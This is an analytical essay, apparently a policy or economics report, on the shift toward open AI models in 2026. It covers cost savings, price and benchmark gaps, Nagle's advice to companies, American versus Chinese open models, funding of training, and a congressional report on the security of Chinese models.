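AT&T has shifted toward open models, which made up 20% of its AI use by May and 40% by the time of Tan's article. Its chief data officer, Andy Markus, said the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. AT&T adapts open models to transcribe calls and help with customer service. It studies Chinese models but uses American ones such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. According to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026), tools that send employees' queries to cheaper models have also cut the cost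 of coding and some other tasks by as much as 56%.

### Prices and capabilities in 2026

The price gap in 2026 depends on which models one compares. According to SnipVote, open models cost an average of $0.28 per million prompt tokens and $1.62 per million completion tokens, about a quarter of what closed models cost. Vercel's August figures imply a larger gap. Open models had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, so the average closed token cost about 7.8 times as much as the average open one. The same calculation for OpenRouter in mid-2025 gives a factor of six.

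The best open models offer a smaller discount. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared list prices in July, assuming nine prompt tokens for each completion token. The median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the best closed model and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index.

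That performance gap can change within weeks. In November, SnipVote gave benchmark scores of 46 for open models and 65 for closed ones, without naming the test or the models. SnipVote's gap may not be comparable with the earlier one, but Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every round of releases. Mozilla found that open models trail by about four months. A fit to data on how long a task models can complete gives 4.4 months, or about 19 weeks. Nagle and Yue found an average wait of 13 weeks in early 2025, but on a single science benchmark, so the difference does not establish that open developers have fallen further behind.

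### Which explanations fit the shift

The rapid change weakens the idea that high switching costs locked buyers into closed models, at least on services built for easy switching. On Vercel's service, changing models takes one line of code. Vercel reports that among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. A company that buys directly from OpenAI and has tuned its software to one model may face much higher switching costs.

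Fear of Chinese models did not prevent the shift either. In the November week that Yicai Global covers, DeepSeek's models ranked first and second on OpenRouter, and six of the top nine were Chinese. Many of the platform's customers are outside the United States, so this ranking is weak evidence about American companies. But Nolan describes two established firms that built their own models on Chinese ones. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document reviews that it had previously run on Anthropic's Claude, and the legal technology company Harvey built on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fine-tuning is another reason to prefer open models, and the price comparison leaves it out. AT&T's choice of Gemma and Llama suggests that security concerns can determine which open model a company uses without stopping it from using one.

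The evidence that buyers overlooked open models is mixed. In July, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's service went to models that had not been there six months earlier. Buyers were responding to new products. If they had only learned about bargains they overlooked in 2025, one would expect them to adopt that year's open models. However, each release also brought publicity that may have informed people who had never considered an open model.

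Rising bills probably made buyers more attentive to price. AT&T looked for cheaper models when its AI costs climbed. For many buyers, ignoring cheaper options could have been reasonable in 2025, when their bills were small, but a mistake a year later.

Price-conscious buyers sometimes chose cheap closed models over open ones. In July, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model, accounted for 85% of OpenAI's added volume on Vercel's service. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* credited cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as open models, with helping businesses control costs.

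Liability may be becoming less of an obstacle. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was discussing arrangements for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi K3. A cautious buyer could then get a Chinese open model from an American company it already deals with. The talks were at an early stage in August, so they cannot explain the growth up to then.

Unmeasured quality remains a strong explanation for buyers' spending. In coding, the largest use on Vercel's service, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. These customers could switch models with a one-line change, and many had already tried cheaper ones. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how capable a model the task requires, then look for a low price among models that meet that requirement. Open models' share of spending more than doubled in July,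 and Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 accounted for the entire increase. Both had been released in the previous two months for long tasks with little supervision, and both cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Customers paid the higher price once open models could do more of the work they had been buying from closed developers.

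## What Nagle recommends to companies and governments

In their paper, Nagle and Yue suggest only that it might be possible to reduce information frictions "through policy or education", and they don't propose a particular policy. Nagle also advises companies in interviews on choosing models, and argues that the United States might gain from investing in them.

### Advice to companies

Nagle told Eastwood that companies should periodically review their use of AI models, as they do their spending on software and infrastructure, and choose "the right tool for the right job". In *Why Open Models Hold Trillions in Future Value*, an interview with the technology news site TFiR, he describes three steps. A company first works out which tasks need the best closed models and which can be done with slightly weaker ones. It then teaches its staff how open and closed models differ in cost, support and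 fine-tuning. Finally, it runs small trials that compare quality and cost on realistic work.

The trials matter most, because they can reveal weaknesses that public benchmarks miss. They also need to include the cost of failures. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open model for programming and other multi-step work. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo cost $1.41 per task in Amazon's coding test, a tenth as much as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, but passed 65.4% of the tasks, against 85.3% for Opus. Ergo saves about $12.70 per task but fails about 20 more tasks per hundred. If each failure costs more than about $64 of an engineer's time, Opus is cheaper overall. A company whose software detects failures automatically could try Ergo first, send only the failed tasks to Opus, and spend less than half of what Opus alone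 would cost.

How often to repeat the trials depends on how fast open models improve. Nagle overstates this speed in his interviews. In TFiR's *Enterprises Leave $24.8B on Table by Choosing Closed AI Models*, he says open models catch up "almost within three or four weeks", but his paper gives an average of 13 weeks for early 2025. A review every few months should therefore catch most changes. It should also cover newer closed models, since some buyers could save money by switching to one.

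Nagle advises companies worried about privacy to run open models on their own servers. But the savings estimate uses the prices of inference providers, and Nagle and Yue note that these specialists work to run models more cheaply than other organisations could. A company that hosts its own model may gain privacy but lose part of the saving, especially if its hardware often sits idle.

Nagle expects companies to keep using both open and closed models. He compares the likely outcome to the market for operating systems, where Linux dominates servers while closed systems thrive on the devices people use directly.

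### The Red Hat comparison

Nagle compares inference providers to Red Hat, which built a business by selling software, training and support around Linux, the free operating system. The providers' customers get the low price of an open model, and the provider takes on the risk of outages and security failures.

The comparison works well when the service fails. If a provider's servers go down or leak prompts, the customer can turn to the company it pays. It is less clear who is responsible when the service works but the model writes insecure code, because the provider did not train the model and its developer may have no contract with the customer. Nagle acknowledges that buyers ask whom they would sue or call for support, and like having a "throat to choke". TFiR adds that open models still lack standard support arrangements. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper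 than closed source competitors*, Nagle notes that closed developers can often give "contractual assurances" that open alternatives cannot.

A support company is also less able to fix a model than to fix Linux. Red Hat's engineers can find and correct faulty lines of code, but a model's weights contain no such lines. Many developers also keep the training data and code secret. Without these, users may be unable to fully audit, improve or secure a model, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. An inference provider can fine-tune the model or filter its output, but it will struggle to guarantee that a fault is gone.

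A customer who buys a model from the company that trained it deals with one firm. This is the case when Amazon sells Ergo and when closed developers sell their own models. The customer's protection still depends on how much liability the seller accepts in the contract.

### American influence abroad

Nagle expects countries with little to spend on AI to adopt whatever capable open models exist. If those models all come from China, he told Eastwood, the United States may lose market influence, as it has in Africa and Asia while China invested in infrastructure there. He concluded that it "may benefit" the United States to invest in frontier models, the most capable ones. American companies already lead in closed frontier models, so he presumably means open ones. He doesn't say how much to invest or whether the government should pay.

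Nagle has seen some of this demand himself. He told TFiR about African governments adapting open models to local languages that most commercial closed models don't yet support. It is less certain that adopting a Chinese model gives China much influence. A country that borrows to build a port or phone network may depend on the builder for decades, but a government with a copy of an open model can keep running it without the developer's help and can replace it more easily. China would gain more influence if users came to rely on new versions or on Chinese cloud services.

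American companies have since released much stronger open models. Most of the capable ones were still Chinese in September 2026, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open model to date (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Two days later, Lambert estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had roughly halved. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one. Lambert called the American models "behind but relevant".

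Ergo narrowed the gap further. Amazon (2026) published these scores, among others:

| Test | Ergo (US, open) | Muse Spark Open (US, open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (US, closed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon's internal coding tasks | 65.4 | 28.1 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 56.6 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 5.1 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 61.2 |
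| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 69.5 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reports, while Ergo scored higher on all three of Amazon's internal tests. Amazon kept the internal tasks out of Ergo's training, but it chose them from its own businesses. On the coding tasks, Ergo cost about 10% less than Kimi. A buyer who wants an American open model for programming can therefore get one that is close to the best Chinese model on some tests and far behind on others.

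Ergo's licence may limit how far its price falls. A company that wants to sell access to the model needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Amazon can therefore restrict the competition among larger providers that Nagle and Yue credit for open models' low prices.

Better American models have not yet displaced Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Ergo is too new to have changed that. But Meta and Amazon released competitive models for their own commercial reasons, which weakens the case for public investment.

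### Who pays for training

Nagle's advice would save buyers money at the expense of companies that train closed models. This could eventually hurt buyers too, by an argument with three premises:

1. The money buyers save is revenue that closed developers lose.
2. Closed developers use that revenue to pay for training.
3. Open developers depend on advances that closed developers make.

If all three are true, a large shift to open models would slow progress in both kinds.

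In Nagle and Yue's simulation, closed developers lose more revenue than buyers save, because what buyers still spend on the reassigned work goes to other companies. Much of the $24.8 billion is therefore a transfer from sellers to buyers, and the gain to the whole economy would be smaller. However, closed developers' actual revenue has kept growing. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% on the previous quarter. Open models were gaining share quickly in the same months. Anthropic might have grown faster without them, but the market has so far expanded enough for both to grow.

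Training probably depends on sales. Nagle and Yue describe inference as the main way developers earn back what they spend on training, although investors also supply money. Volunteers can write open source software with little more than their own time, but Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that training a model also requires costly hardware and energy. Open models earned only about 4% of revenue on OpenRouter in 2025, so their sales could not have replaced much of this funding.

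Whether open developers depend on closed ones is harder to establish. They may do so partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Artzi writes that if such claims hold, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", but some researchers doubt the claims. Distillation may also be getting harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* explains that training now relies more on complex practice environments and the prompts used in them, which closed developers can easily hide. If open developers rely on distillation, they could fall behind even if buyers' spending doesn't change.

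One reply to the objection is that open models keep the prices of closed models down. Patience argues that they can do this without winning much of the market, so even buyers who never switch benefit. This is a good answer to fears of monopoly, but price pressure does not help pay for training. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, which would leave little room for large price cuts unless its costs also fell.

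The better reply is that companies have their own reasons to train and release open models. Amazon can earn money by hosting Ergo on its own chips, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that train or run models. Nagle and Yue leave the study of these incentives to other researchers.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated the incentives for openness using 95 open models from five developers. They scored how open each model was, counted the outside developers building on it, and calculated the returns that would make the owners' choices profitable. Short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate cost of openness. They attribute the rest to long-term benefits from the data, bug reports and techniques that outside developers produce, which the owner can use in its next model. An additional 100 outside developers was associated with an increase of about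 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale where the median model scored 0.17.

Jamison and Yu inferred the long-term benefit, since they observed neither the costs of openness nor the later profits. They assume companies choose the most profitable degree of openness, but a company that released models for prestige, or because its government encouraged it, could look the same in their data.

Their estimates also suggest that openness attracts fewer additional users as models improve. Above a quality score of about 0.43, more openness predicted less adoption. Developers near the frontier may therefore have the least reason to release their best work openly. Meta's behaviour in October fits this pattern. It kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed and gave away Muse Spark Open three days later. Developers may have enough private incentive to supply good open models somewhat behind the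 frontier, but open models at the frontier may need public money.

### The security objection

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Their committees had investigated for seven months and received briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor coding tool. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairs make 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and they want an American programme to build open models.

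The chairs agree with Nagle about much of the problem and share his concern about dependence on China. They find that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative. Their proposals are more specific than his. The Jerusalem Post reports that they want the government to give developers of American open models access to federal computers and to use those models in its own agencies.

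The chairs disagree with Nagle about what makes a model foreign. He distinguishes a model's origin from its host and says the host is what matters for privacy. The chairs argue that a model carries its developer's influence wherever it runs, even after another company has adapted and renamed it, so running Qwen on an American server would not satisfy them.

Nagle and the chairs describe different risks. Nagle discusses who receives a company's data, while the chairs warn that a Chinese model's behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Their warning is a reason for caution in sensitive systems, but it does not show that the models in use are unsafe.

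Some of the chairs' evidence concerns attackers, whom a bar on contractors would not stop. For example, the chairs cite breaches at several South Korean banks by an attacker who used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and nobody can recall the copies. Frank adds in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that foreign open models will remain available even if the United States restricts its own developers.

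The ban would also cost some buyers money, since most of the open models behind the 2025 savings estimate were Chinese. Ergo would now reduce that cost, at least for programming.

In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Both measures focus on a model's origin, so they would not necessarily correct buyers' misconceptions about where their data goes.
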